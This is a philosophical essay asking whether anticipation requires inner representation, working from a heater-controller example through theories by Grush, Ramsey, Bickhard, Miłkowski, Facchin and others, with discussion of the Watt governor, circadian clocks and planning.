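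Offline running matters to the argument because an emulator that runs in step with a moving arm could be described as just a faster signal about the arm. When the emulator runs offline, the arm is still, and the emulator's states match nothing that is going on. At most one of the two temperatures that the controller worked out can come true, so at least one describes an outcome that never happens, which a signal of a coming event cannot do.

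It also makes knowledge available for more than one purpose. Pezzulo gives the example of a cup of wine. A hand about to lift the cup has a grip suited to its weight, but this knowledge of the weight can only be used for lifting. By simulating the lift, a person can come to know that the cup is half full and use this to decide whether to drink, to buy more wine or to use the cup as a paperweight. The forecasting rule had a similar advantage over the wired controller, because its forecast of a gust was equally useful for a target of 20 and a target of 18.

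### Ramsey's job description challenge

An engineer can explain everything the wired controller does without mentioning representation. A draught closes a contact, which completes a circuit and turns on the heater. Saying that the contact represents a gust seems to add nothing. Under William Ramsey's *job description challenge*, anyone who calls an inner state a representation must say what it does in the system that amounts to representing rather than merely passing on a cause. According to Miłkowski's (2015) *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, Ramsey thinks that simple feature detectors and tracking mechanisms fail this test, although many scientists call them representations. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu account would count the wire's signal as a representation because of what it is for, but to meet Ramsey's challenge one would have to say what the signal does that an ordinary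 relay does not.

Ramsey accepts that *structural representations* meet the challenge. The parts of a structural representation are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. On an accurate map, the church lies between the bridge and the station because the real church does. A walker can therefore use the map in place of the town to find a route she has never taken and nobody has described to her. An emulator works as a map of what different commands would lead to, because its states follow one another as the temperatures of the real room would under those commands.

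Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have developed this answer. On their account, a structural representation resembles its target in structure, guides action, can work when the system is not in contact with the target, and lets the system detect errors. They also argue that the resemblance is a cause of the system's success. In the stone house, for example, if someone alters the controller's model so that the modelled walls cool twice as fast as the real ones, the heater starts too early every night. The more closely the model matches the real walls, the better the timing. Other philosophers make the same kind of claim for the generative models of predictive processing.

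Marco Facchin objects that some detectors have all of these features too, so the features cannot be what makes something a representation. A slightly better draught sensor, whose signal grows with the strength of the draught, can illustrate his point. The order of its signals from weak to strong resembles the order of the gusts, and the signal guides the heater. A short circuit can produce the signal when there is no draught, and if the room then overheats, a monitoring circuit could register that something went wrong. Yet the sensor still looks like a relay with a variable output. Either simple sensors do represent, or the four conditions do not answer Ramsey.

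A defender can reply that the emulator works without contact in a much stronger sense than the sensor does. An emulator lets a controller try out a command, get the result, and try out another from there. A short circuit gives the heater's sensor one false signal, which does not let the heater's controller do any of this. I find no such ability in a graded sensor, however finely graded.

 

The drawback of this reply is that it makes offline use the criterion for being a representation. Resemblance then explains only why the results of offline use are so often right.

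### What makes a state about the future

Even if the controller's −4 is a representation, something must make it a forecast of tonight's minimum rather than a record of last night's. Chrisley divides the problem into four questions about any anticipation: what makes it an anticipation, what makes it about a particular object, what makes it about a particular time, and what makes it an anticipation of one thing about that object rather than another.

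How a system uses a state can settle whether the state is an anticipation. If a state makes someone hold out a hand in the right shape for catching, it is reasonable to call it an anticipation that a ball will come past. But its use alone does not settle which ball it is about. Philosophers usually explain how a thought picks out a particular thing by a causal link between the two, and a future event offers no such link. Chrisley responds that objects last, so the ball that will pass in two seconds is the same ball that has already affected the catcher's eye. Where there has been no contact, he suggests that the anticipation is not about a particular thing. Someone who expects a car in front of them on tomorrow's drive expects whichever car is there. By the same reasoning, tonight's forecast can be about a particular cold front, because weather stations have already measured it, but a forecast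 of frost is about whatever frost the front brings.

The time an inner state represents depends partly on how the system uses the state and partly on when the state occurs. The system's use of the state may make it about what will happen in two minutes. If the state occurs at 12:00, it is about 12:02, and the same state an hour later would be about 13:02.

Chrisley thinks the last question, what determines the content of an anticipation, is perhaps the hardest. Causal theories, which usually take a representation to be about whatever caused it, fail for anticipations because a future event cannot have caused the present state. Millikan's history-based theory does better. On this theory, a state is about the condition that its earlier copies varied with, if that relation explains why the state kept being copied. Suppose a state in an animal's ancestors tended to occur shortly before a predator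 came, it made them run, and the survivors passed it on. The state's relation to a later event then helps explain why it exists today, so it can be about a later event. This doesn't require the future to affect the present, because the events that explain the state are all in the past. The state can also be wrong, since it may occur on a day when no predator comes.

Chrisley's puzzle about the predator remains, because the animal's state could mean either that the predator will arrive in thirty seconds or that it is now thirty seconds away. In the animal's history, the two conditions nearly always occurred together. But if the predator turns back after ten seconds, the state was right about where the predator was and wrong about where it would be. A follower of Millikan could argue that the state survived because of the cases in which the predator arrived, since running from one that turned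 back brought no benefit. But a predator had to be nearby before it could arrive, and natural selection favoured running under either description of the danger.

The animal's later behavior may help more than its history in deciding whether the state is about the predator's arrival or its present position. If the animal looks back after thirty seconds, finds no predator and is slower to run next time, it has treated the state as a prediction that the predator would arrive. If it checks only where the predator was when the state occurred, it has treated the state as being about the predator's position at that moment. If it runs and never checks, there may be no reason to prefer either description.

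### Anticipations that a system can find to be false

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard argues that representation begins with anticipation, because an anticipation is the most primitive thing that can be true or false. This reverses the usual explanation, in which a system first has representations and then uses some of them to anticipate.

He starts with systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn and draws in fresh oxygen. A bacterium can also switch between ways of keeping itself going. It swims on while the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles when the sugar is decreasing, and the change in sugar simply triggers the switch. An animal that could do several things in the same situation also needs some indication of which interactions are available, so that it can select one. Such an indication implies that the surroundings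 are suitable for that interaction, which can be false.

Bickhard's example is a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly. When a fly is in a certain place, the frog's visual system enters a certain state, which the frog's history has connected with tongue-flicking. According to Bickhard, the frog represents only that it is in a situation for flicking its tongue and eating, not that a fly is there. The fly's presence is a condition that must hold if the flick is to succeed, and such conditions implicitly make up the content of the anticipation. Bickhard distinguishes what a state is in contact with from what it represents. He thinks theories that explain content by correspondence confuse the two, and so cannot explain error. If a state represents flies because it corresponds to them, it is correct whenever the correspondence holds and is not a representation at all when it fails.

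Bickhard also argues that a theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors, as well as how it can make them. Animals learn from their mistakes, so it is not enough for an observer to be able to detect them. If the frog flicks its tongue and gets nothing, the interaction has not gone as indicated, and the frog itself may be able to detect this.

On Bickhard's account, biological function sets the standard by which a representation is right or wrong. He says this is compatible with explaining functions by evolutionary history, as Millikan does, but he rejects that explanation on other grounds. Suppose molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a lion in a zoo. On a history-based theory, the zoo lion's heart has the function of pumping blood and the copy's heart has no function, although the two would behave identically. Bickhard concludes that functions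 of this kind make no causal difference, because the past can affect what happens next only through the present state. Millikan's defenders can accept this and say that a function explains why a heart exists and what counts as its failure, not what makes it beat.

Bickhard's anticipations concern what the system could do now. The frog anticipates that a tongue-flick would succeed if it made one, which is quite different from forecasting that there will be frost in four hours. Bickhard extends the account by letting these indications of possible action branch and link up. A child's toy block offers many ways of looking at it and handling it, some of which become available only after the child turns the block over or opens the toy box it is in. Long chains of such conditions could reach far into the future, but they would cover only what the system's own actions could lead to. A frost that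 comes whatever anyone does would have to enter the chain as a condition on some action, such as warming the house.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) also builds on error detection, and addresses a problem for backward-looking theories. In Fred Dretske's influential theory, a state gets its content when learning puts it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. If "indicates" means perfect correlation, the theory has no room for the mistakes that learners constantly make. If it means something looser, the state has too many candidate contents. For example, a state in a bird's brain that controls pecking may correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks.

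Buckner instead defines a state's content as whatever error-correcting learning would make the state better at indicating in the learner's environment, if learning changes it at all. His three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. Buckner says that her concept already meant *cat*, although she could not yet tell cats from tigers, because correction would predictably lead her to apply it to cats alone. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies, has no content of this kind.

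This does not require knowledge of the future or backward causation. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers because they have learned to associate these with ducks. When the decoy does not quack, the mismatch leads to a change in the concept, and this can happen without any representation that the concept will come to mean *duck*. A change may be bad, but bad changes tend to cause further errors and so tend not to last.

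The theory is forward-looking in how it fixes content, but that content need not be about the future. The girl's concept, for example, applied to an animal in front of her. For the question of foresight, the theory offers an account of how a state can be about something the system cannot yet reliably detect, as long as its mistakes would lead it to do so.

### Miłkowski's account of truth conditions

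Miłkowski combines several of these ideas into a general account of representational mechanisms. Such a mechanism must make information available to the system, and that information must change what the system is ready to do, even if no action follows. The mechanism must also be able to refer to a target, if there is one, identify the target's characteristics, and evaluate its information about the target. A forecasting controller, for example, might refer to tonight's weather, identify a minimum temperature of −4, and later evaluate that forecast by comparing it with the actual temperature.

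Under the evaluation requirement, a mousetrap does not count as wanting to catch mice, because nothing in it changes in the appropriate way if it catches a finger instead. Miłkowski also excludes the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, because it responds to the engine without checking its own earlier signals. Negative feedback, which changes what a system does next, is not enough for evaluation in his sense. The system must also detect an error in information it already had.

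A system can detect such errors in several ways. It may compare independent sources of information about the same thing. It may act as if an earlier action worked, and learn that it did not when the later action fails. Or it may predict a future state, wait, and compare the prediction with what it senses. Anticipatory mechanisms of this last kind typically use the difference to improve later predictions. Miłkowski argues that this gives the anticipation a truth value, because the system produces it for later evaluation and can itself find it false. His main example is rats, which appear to evaluate routes through a maze before taking them.

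On Miłkowski's account, a prediction is a representation because the system evaluates it, but the error signal used to evaluate it need not represent anything. He says the signal only registers a difference between two physical states. If it had to represent the error, another part of the system would have to evaluate the signal, and a further part would have to evaluate that evaluation, without end.

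By this standard the forecasting rule from the room example falls short. After a false alarm that leaves the room at 23 degrees, it corrects the room but does nothing about the forecast, and it will trust the next bulletin just as much. A small addition would change this. The equation for the room's temperature lets the rule work out, after the event, how strong the gust was:

d(t) = T(t) + u(t−1) − T(t+1)

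After the false alarm this gives 20 + 3 − 23 = 0, whereas the forecast was 3. If the rule then halves the weight it gives to bulletins, it has corrected how it forecasts. Such a *self-checking rule* has much of what Miłkowski asks for.

Miłkowski requires only that the mechanism be able to evaluate its information in some cases, so his standard can allow forecasts that nobody can check, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse three centuries from now. The astronomer has checked plenty of other predictions and would have noticed if they had failed. A sealed controller that overwrites every estimate before the night is over cannot check any of them. Its estimates guide the heater, but on this account they are neither true nor false. Anyone who thinks an unchecked forecast can still be mistaken will disagree.

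### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that any theory of this kind has explained content. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but the rings do not represent that age and cannot misrepresent it. The same is true of inner states that vary with things in the world. Content can be true or false, and Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining how it arises from such relations the *hard problem of content*. They think that nobody has solved it for minds without language. In their view, animals, and people when they are not using language, have "basic minds", which respond to the world intelligently but have no content.

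Miłkowski agrees that neither correlation nor resemblance amounts to content. He argues that this is not an objection to his account, on which content comes from control that the system evaluates. Tree rings have no content on this account, because they control nothing in the tree and no part of the tree checks them.

Hutto also objects that content makes no causal difference. In a computer, only a symbol's physical form affects what happens next, not its meaning. Miłkowski replies that the state of the keyboard and the software explains why certain letters appear on a screen, but not why they form a meaningful sentence when the keyboard could have sent countless other sequences. To explain that, one has to mention that the writer knows English and had something to say, which also explains why the writer corrects a typing error. This is persuasive in the case of writers, but Hutto and Myin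 already accept that people who use language have content. The disputed cases are animals and machines whose checking involves no language.

For those cases the question is whether detecting a mismatch is already detecting a falsehood, and the self-checking rule can be used to test this. In each row of the table, the bulletin forecasts a gust of 3 and the rule sends 3 at step 2. In two of the rows, the heater's fuse has blown, so no heat arrives.

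| What happens | Reading at step 4 | Gust the rule works out | Does the rule find an error in the forecast? | Was the forecast true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gust, heater works | 20 | 3 | No | Yes |
| No gust, heater works | 23 | 0 | Yes | No |
| No gust, fuse blown | 20 | 3 | No | No |
| Gust, fuse blown | 17 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

When the fuse has blown, the rule finds no error in a false forecast and finds an error in a true one. A mismatch is therefore fallible evidence that the forecast of a gust was false. The rule can still detect falsehoods some of the time, just as people can even though they sometimes misjudge whether their predictions came true. But the comparison cannot be what makes the forecast a forecast of a *gust*. If it were, the forecast would be false whenever the rule found an error, and the last row would be impossible.

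One could say that the rule predicts only that the thermometer will read 20 at step 4. That prediction fails in exactly the rows where the rule finds an error, but predicting a thermometer reading falls well short of foresight about the weather. Buckner's theory suggests how a system's forecasts could come to be about the weather itself. A system that also had a wind gauge and a sensor on the fuse could learn from its mistakes to tell a missing gust from a missing supply of heat, and its forecasts would then follow gusts more closely. The self-checking rule cannot learn this distinction and can only give the bulletin less weight.

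Miłkowski also requires more than comparison. A robot that scans raw data for accidental changes detects a kind of error, but he says that this is not representation unless the data describe something. The best explanation of the system has to mention a target. This requirement makes the account more plausible, but it also makes it depend partly on the explainer's judgement. Hutto and Myin can ask what makes the target part of the system's own workings and not just part of the explanation.

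When a forecast differs from the reading, the self-checking rule changes how it forecasts, not the reading. When the room differs from its target, the rule changes the room and leaves the target alone. These two patterns of correction match the two directions of fit, which gives some reason to say that the rule treats its forecast as something that should match the world. This is a better answer to the complaint that a mismatch is only a difference between two numbers, like yesterday's temperature and today's, which can differ without either being false.

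Miłkowski's own answer to the complaint appeals to reward. An animal could accurately predict that it will die of thirst if it does not drink, and it would encounter no prediction error as it died. Real rats look for water instead. He concludes that reward signals are more than signs of a mismatch, because they indicate whether the animal's action was appropriate, which has biological significance. The example shows that an animal needs a goal as well as accurate predictions. But thirst explains only why the rat cares whether there is water at the end of the path, not what makes its expectation of water false when the path is dry.

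Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take the demand for significance much further. They argue that a mechanism can fit a computational description perfectly without its inner states mattering to it. One of their examples is a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back motor commands, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of agency or understanding. They attribute this to the loss of the body and metabolism that give neural activity its significance in a living rat. Their subject is consciousness, though, and a forecast might be true or false without anyone being conscious of it. If they are right about significance, the self-checking rule has a forecast of the weather even though nothing is at stake for it, unlike the bacterium in its sugar, which has no such forecast.

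## The view that anticipation needs no representation

Philosophers who reject inner representation can accept that a heater cannot act on a coming frost unless something in the present varies with that frost. They deny that this something must be inside the heater or stand in for the frost. The wired controller, for example, responds only to a draught under the door.

In regular surroundings, useful cues are common, and evolution or learning can link each cue to a suitable response. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* mentions strains of bacteria and yeast that prepare for a stress when they meet a cue associated with it. A fielder may be able to reach a high ball without predicting where it will land, by running so that the ball keeps moving in a certain way in his view. Some philosophers interpret even predictive processing as working without representations, and Hutto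 and Myin's hard problem of content gives them a separate reason to avoid positing any.

### Robots that consult the world

In traditional artificial intelligence designs, a robot updated an internal map from its sensors, used the map to make a plan and sent the plan to its motors. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, instead builds robots from "activity producers" that run in parallel. Each connects directly to the world through perception and action, with little communication between them. For example, one might turn the wheels away from nearby objects while another keeps the robot moving forward. Brooks reports that his robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

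A robot with a distance sensor can turn before it hits a wall. This behaviour is anticipatory, but the control is reactive, because the current distance reading determines the turn. The robot does not need to store the wall's position because it can take another reading.

Brooks mainly objected to the assumption that a robot needs an objective model in which it identifies and tracks each object over time. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that borrows his title, quotes his later remark that critics often faulted him for advocating "absolutely no representation". His robots are good evidence that much sensible behaviour needs no such model, but weaker evidence about foresight. If someone is going to lock a door in an hour, a robot that works only from present readings can't choose another route now unless it can already sense some difference.

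### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a different replacement for the digital computer as a model of the mind: James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load changes. A computer could do this job in steps, by measuring the speed, calculating how far to move the throttle valve, moving it and starting again, but Watt's device has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens.

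Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, gives the equation for the arms. With θ for their angle from the vertical, ω for the engine's speed, and primes for rates of change, it is

θ'' = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ'

Here n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r reflects friction at the hinges. Once the arms settle, θ' and θ'' are zero and the equation reduces to (nω)² cos θ = g/l. Arms 25 centimetres long would hang at about 37 degrees when the spindle turns 67 times a minute, and at about 52 degrees when it turns 76 times a minute.

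The speed and the angle continuously determine each other, with the angle acting on the speed through the valve. Van Gelder argued that this relationship is too complex to describe as one thing standing in for another, and that calling the angle a representation of the speed adds nothing to the equations. He extended the argument to minds, proposing that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends this as an open empirical hypothesis.

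Bechtel agrees that the governor is a better model of the mind than the computer is, but he thinks the governor contains a representation. The valve cannot respond directly to the engine's speed, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form the linkage could use. Bechtel holds that we cannot explain how the governor works without mentioning this encoding.

Anthony Chemero, another philosopher, objected that talk of representation does no work once the equations are available. Bechtel replies with an analysis by Nielsen, who solved the equation for the speed:

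ω = (1/n) √[ (θ'' + (g/l) sin θ + r θ') / (cos θ sin θ) ]

The angle of the arms, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the engine's speed at that moment. The angle alone is not enough, because the arms pass through the same angle when rising and when falling. On this analysis, the equations describe what the arms represent, so they are compatible with the representational account.

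The algebra shows that the governor's arms carry information about the engine's speed, which van Gelder could accept. Bechtel also argues that a controller must carry information about whatever it controls, and that its inner states are representations because it uses that information to regulate. By this standard, the thermometer in a thermostat represents the temperature. Miłkowski sets a higher standard and denies that the governor represents, because it never checks its own earlier signals.

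Suppose the belt driving the spindle slips. The arms sink although the engine is running at full speed, so the valve opens and the engine races. Bechtel can say the arms misrepresented the speed. Miłkowski can reply that nothing in the governor could detect this, so only the engineer can call it a mistake. They agree about everything the governor does, and no further measurement of the engine would settle which standard is right.

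The dispute over whether the governor uses representations matters less for foresight than one might expect, because the governor is a reactive controller. When a workshop connects ten more sewing machines to the engine, the engine has to slow down before the governor opens the valve. If Bechtel is right, the governor's arms represent the engine's present speed, not the coming load. If van Gelder is right, a machine can regulate itself without representations, but it doesn't follow that a machine can anticipate events without them.

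### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, who works on anticipatory systems, distinguishes two kinds of anticipation. Riegler explains in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition* that *weak anticipation* comes from a model of the system, as in Rosen's definition, whereas *strong anticipation* comes from the system's own physical organisation. "Strong" does not mean more accurate or more intelligent.

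Riegler thinks that anticipation in animals is strong and results from *canalization*, in which a system's organisation leaves it few possible paths. Someone who sits down at the top of a water chute will reach the pool without needing a model of the bends. A greylag goose that finds an egg outside its nest rolls it back with its bill, correcting for sideways movement on the way. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway, the goose carries on until its bill reaches the nest. Animals that hibernate prepare for winter even if they have never lived through one.

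Canalization explains anticipatory behaviour well, but these examples fall short of foresight. The goose without its egg is like the fixed schedule that sends heat after the gust has moved. Riegler himself describes a range from inborn, inflexible anticipation to intelligent anticipation, in which an animal can think of a remote future that its current state does not determine.

He also argues against inner models in general, by appeal to the *frame problem*. A creature that planned by working out the consequences of its possible actions would have too many consequences to consider, and sorting the relevant from the irrelevant would only add to the work. This is a serious problem for a planner that reasons from a large stock of facts about the world. It doesn't arise for the forecasting rule, whose model of a single room includes only a temperature, a supply of heat and a gust.

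### Anticipating synchronization

A better example of strong anticipation comes from physics. Henning Voss showed that a system can run ahead of the one driving it, an effect called anticipating synchronization. Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey have used this effect to argue that strong anticipation could underlie the behaviour of living things.

Suppose that x is the number of adult flies in a cage. Adults die at a rate a, and new adults emerge from eggs laid s days earlier, in numbers that depend on how many adults there were at that time. A second quantity, y, shrinks at the same rate a, but it gains the newcomers as soon as the eggs are laid. The equations are

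x'(t) = −a x(t) + f( x(t−s) )

y'(t) = −a y(t) + f( x(t) )

where f gives the number of newcomers. To see that y can run s days ahead of x, write the first equation for the later time t+s:

x'(t+s) = −a x(t+s) + f( x(t) )

This is the equation for y with x(t+s) in place of y(t), so y(t) = x(t+s) is a solution. If y starts somewhere else, let e(t) = y(t) − x(t+s) be the deviation. Subtracting one equation from the other removes f and leaves

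e'(t) = −a e(t), so that e(t) = e(0) exp(−at)

If a is 0.5 per day and y starts 40 flies too high, the error falls to about 15 flies after two days and to less than one after eight.

The flies that will emerge in s days are already in the eggs, and they affect y sooner than they affect x, so no information comes back from the future. For the same reason, y can't anticipate anything that comes from outside. Suppose s is 14 days and a keeper accidentally kills 40 adults on day 30. On day 16, y was 40 too high as an anticipation of day 30. The error then shrinks at the usual rate, without anything in y having registered it. Likewise, this arrangement could not warn of a gust that strikes the room from outside.

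It is hard to say whether y is a model of x, but there is a good case that it is. Both follow the same rule, with the same a and f, and if someone changes f in the equation for y, y no longer matches the later x. The resemblance therefore explains the success, which is what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require of a structural representation.

Defenders of strong anticipation can answer that y never works anything out in advance. It responds at every moment to the present value of x, and the coupling keeps it ahead. Defenders can add that the flies resemble y just as y resembles the flies, yet nobody would call the flies a model of y. These defenders would rather describe x and y as one system, part of which runs ahead of the rest.

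A small change to the wiring tells in favour of the first answer. Once y is running s days ahead, y(t−s) equals x(t), so y's own past can replace the signal from x:

y'(t) = −a y(t) + f( y(t−s) )

With a memory of its last s days, y could now keep running without x, much like Grush's emulator running offline. The new connection makes y independent of x, but y already had the matching structure and lacked only a use. It is a forecast that guides action only if something uses it, as when the keeper orders food according to y.

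Running ahead of x also gives no control over it. The derivation assumes that y does not affect x. A controller that used y to change the number of flies would alter the equation for x, and it would have to account for its own effects, as the forecasting rule does.

A related arrangement comes closer to what Miłkowski wants. Here x follows a rule x' = g(x) without any delay, and y follows the same rule with a correction:

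y'(t) = g( y(t) ) + k [ x(t) − y(t−s) ]

If y is exactly s ahead, the bracket is zero and y follows the rule. Otherwise the bracket is the difference between what x is now and what y was s days ago, and it pushes y back towards the right path, provided the delay is short enough and k is suitable. The system therefore keeps an earlier anticipation of x, compares it with the actual x and adjusts y. Researchers who present this as anticipation without a model would need to explain why that comparison is not a test of a prediction.

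### Clocks in living cells

Circadian clocks fall between the governor and the emulator. Fruit flies emerge from their pupae at dawn, and chipmunks forage at the hours when predators are least dangerous. Daily activities like these stay on schedule even without daylight or temperature changes, so something inside the organism must be keeping time.

In mammals, the main clock is in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain region just above the point where the optic nerves meet. Bechtel describes how its cells produce a daily cycle. When a protein called PER is scarce, the cell copies the *per* gene and makes more PER. PER builds up, moves into the cell's nucleus and, together with other proteins, stops the copying. As the PER there breaks down, copying starts again. One round takes about 24 hours. Signals from the eye shift the cycle to keep it in step with day and night, a process biologists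 call *entrainment*.

Bechtel argues that the cycle represents the time of day because it meets the two conditions he applied to the governor. It carries information about the time because of entrainment, and the rest of the body uses that information. Rats lose their daily rhythms of drinking and movement when researchers destroy this region, and a transplant can restore the rhythm of movement. If the donor is a mutant with a longer or shorter cycle, the recipient's behaviour follows the donor's cycle.

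A critic can describe the same facts as a cycle in the cell that light keeps in step with the cycle of day and night. A pendulum also keeps swinging after the last push, and no one concludes from this that it represents the push. Bechtel accepts that most oscillations in organisms represent nothing outside them. He thinks the clock is different because activities elsewhere in the body need to happen at the right time of day and rely on the clock for this.

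The difference matters when a clock drifts. Suppose a mouse in constant darkness has a clock with a 23.5-hour cycle. After ten days the clock is five hours ahead of the sun. According to Bechtel's account, the clock misrepresents the time, while according to his critic it is only out of sync with the sun.

The way light resets the clock gives Bechtel some support. Light resets it only during the clock's own night, most strongly just after its dusk and just before its dawn. The clock therefore shifts when light arrives at a phase that is normally dark, which is at least like correcting an error. Nothing comparable happens in the governor, whose arms store no earlier estimate for a new signal to contradict. But a critic can still describe the shift as an ordinary physical effect of light on a cell.

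Even if the clock represents the time, the time is a fact about the present. Chrisley's puzzle about the predator applies here too, because a state of the clock could mean that it is now an hour before dawn or that dawn will come in an hour. The clock is also poor at prediction, since it adapts over several days to a lasting change in the hours of light but can't prepare an animal for one unusually dark morning. It is like the timer in the stone house with a mechanism for resetting itself, which would keep the correct time but couldn't predict a frost that night.

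### The representation-hungry challenge

In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that opponents of representation had picked easy cases, in which a signal from the surroundings was available to drive the behaviour. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if its target is absent or abstract. Facchin explains that a target is absent when it sends no signal the agent can rely on, as with tomorrow morning's coffee, and abstract when its signals are too varied or unruly to use directly. The pope's belongings, for example, are an abstract target because they include a ring, robes and a staff, which have no common appearance.

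Every future event is absent in this sense, so foresight is representation-hungry by definition. In one of Clark and Toribio's examples, macaques avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to the groomer's aid. They still avoid these monkeys long after the grooming has stopped. It is difficult to see how they could do this without storing something about the grooming and about who ranks above whom. Clark and Toribio claimed only that no one had yet shown how to explain such behaviour without representations, not that it was impossible.

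Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that the absence of a target is not in itself a reason to posit a representation. They imagine someone who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. After the sideboard is removed, she still walks the same curve in the dark. If she needed no representation of the sideboard while it was there, removing it can't have given her one.

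They apply the same reasoning to mental imagery. If seeing is a skilled way of exploring the surroundings with the eyes and body, imagining might partly repeat that activity, and people do make similar eye movements when imagining a thing and when looking at it. Whether imagery needs representations would then depend on whether perception does.

The sideboard example shows that absence alone is not enough to require representation. But the woman walks around the empty space because her path does not vary with whether the sideboard is there, whereas foresight has to vary with something absent. If she hears that a delivery firm will leave a wardrobe in the hallway tomorrow, and moves a lamp today to make room, her behaviour depends on an object that has never been there, which a habit formed around past objects does not explain.

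### Plans as the hardest case

Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that planning would still be a problem for critics even if they could explain thought about absent and abstract things. Thinking about the future happens in the present, but a plan must also last and guide further decisions and actions as circumstances change. His example is the intention to take a holiday in April somewhere with beautiful beaches. The person has yet to choose a place, a date or a means of travel, but the intention already directs those choices.

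Schlosser considers how critics of representation could explain why someone in an office in January acts on a plan for a beach holiday. They could appeal to *affordances*, the opportunities for action that a person perceives directly in a situation, as when a chair offers a seat, but there is no beach in the office to perceive. Habits don't explain the action either, because this may be the person's first holiday, and even if every step is habitual, the combination can be new. Critics could also say that the person repeats the original deliberation, but that would be a strange way to keep to a plan, and people do not go over their reasons again each time they act on one.

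Dispositions account better for simple plans. Someone who decides to invite a friend to dinner when they next meet may only have acquired a disposition to speak at that moment. Schlosser accepts this but points out that a vague plan specifies no particular action, so the person has nothing definite to be disposed to do. In dynamical terms, one might identify the plan with an attractor, a condition towards which a system tends to move. To serve as the plan, the attractor would have to be a stable state of the person with abstract content and a place for sub-goals, and Schlosser thinks this describes a mental representation.

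He presents this as a challenge rather than a proof. Its weakest point is his assumption that an inner state must be either a representation or a disposition to particular behaviour. A critic could suggest a disposition to look for more definite options that becomes active whenever travel comes up. But this disposition would have to make the person stop at an advertisement for a beach in April and pass over one for skiing in March. If it is that selective in so many situations, it is hard to say how it differs from a state that specifies the holiday.

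Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld reply to the original challenge by extending the concept of affordances. They treat imagining and planning as skilled engagement with possibilities for action, continuous with the skill of a driver or a climber. A designer planning a building, for example, might sketch it, make a cardboard model, turn the model around and change it, seeing from each version what to try next. This is a plausible account of much planning, but it leaves open Schlosser's question about the time between sessions, when the designer is away from the model and turns down other work because she will need to work on the building in May.

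### Whether the surroundings already hold the information

Facchin instead argues that the challenge never arises. Clark and Toribio infer that an agent must carry information about a target internally when the target sends no signal. This tacitly assumes that nothing else in the environment supplies the information, and Facchin thinks that something usually does.

His main example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral. It is about 60 kilometres away, and no signal from it reaches her. She has never been to Milan, so she has no mental map of the city. She gets to the cathedral by following signs, looking at maps in the metro and asking people.

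Facchin adds many other cases. Bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks so they don't have to remember it. Some wasps use a chemical to mark places they have visited. Researchers usually look for a neural network's representations in its middle layers, but a simple network without any can tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, even though no single feature of the echo distinguishes them. As for the macaques, Facchin notes that dominant ones often display visible signs of their rank, and that those that groom each other tend to stay close together. He thinks researchers should rule out simple associations with cues like these before positing representations.

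Facchin also argues that the challenge fails by its supporters' own standards. They usually hold that an image on the retina is ambiguous and that signals from a moving limb arrive too late to control it. On that view, perceived objects count as abstract and the moving body as absent, so ordinary movement is representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio concede that simple robots move around without representations, so he concludes that the challenge has already been met. This argument proves less than Facchin wants, because a way of coping with a delay of a fraction of a second won't necessarily work for a holiday three months away, even if both count as absence.

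His first argument is stronger, and a plan for something new is a good test of it. Benedetta's journey is new to her, but other people foresaw that visitors to Milan would want the cathedral and put up signs. The owner of the stone house is a better example. She learns on Thursday that the electricity company will cut the power from midnight to six on Friday night. The forecast is for frost, her heater is electric, and this has never happened to her before. She decides to run the heater from Friday morning, so that the walls will be warm enough to keep the room comfortable until the power returns.

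Each fact she needs is available. The company's notice gives the hours, the bulletin gives the temperature, and the heater's manual may give the time the walls take to warm. But she can't look up that she should start heating on Friday morning, because nobody has put these facts together for her house. Facchin allows information to be available indirectly, through things the agent does, so he could say that she only has to ask an engineer or work it out on paper. But then either the engineer combines the facts, or her figures on paper stand in for Friday night and guide what she does on Friday morning.

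Her surroundings can therefore remove her need for an inner representation, but in both versions a representation of the coming night exists somewhere. Benedetta's signs and maps are representations too. Facchin does not object to public representations, and his argument concerns only those inside the head. It is therefore a better argument against the need for an *inner* representation than against the need for any representation.

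The owner might also make her plan in bed on Thursday with the light off. Facchin sets aside cases such as dreaming, when a person takes in no useful information, because they are exceptional and he claims only that environments are informative in general. That defence of his claim is fair, but planning in the dark is common, and anyone who holds that foresight never needs an inner representation has to explain it too. Facchin says he is not defending that position.

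The signs alone also don't determine which ones Benedetta follows. Malpensa has signs for trains, taxis and toilets, and she follows those for the train because she wants to see the cathedral. Facchin replies that explaining how she selects them is a separate task from showing that the information is there. For foresight, explaining the selection is more important, since the passenger beside her has the same signs available but is going home.

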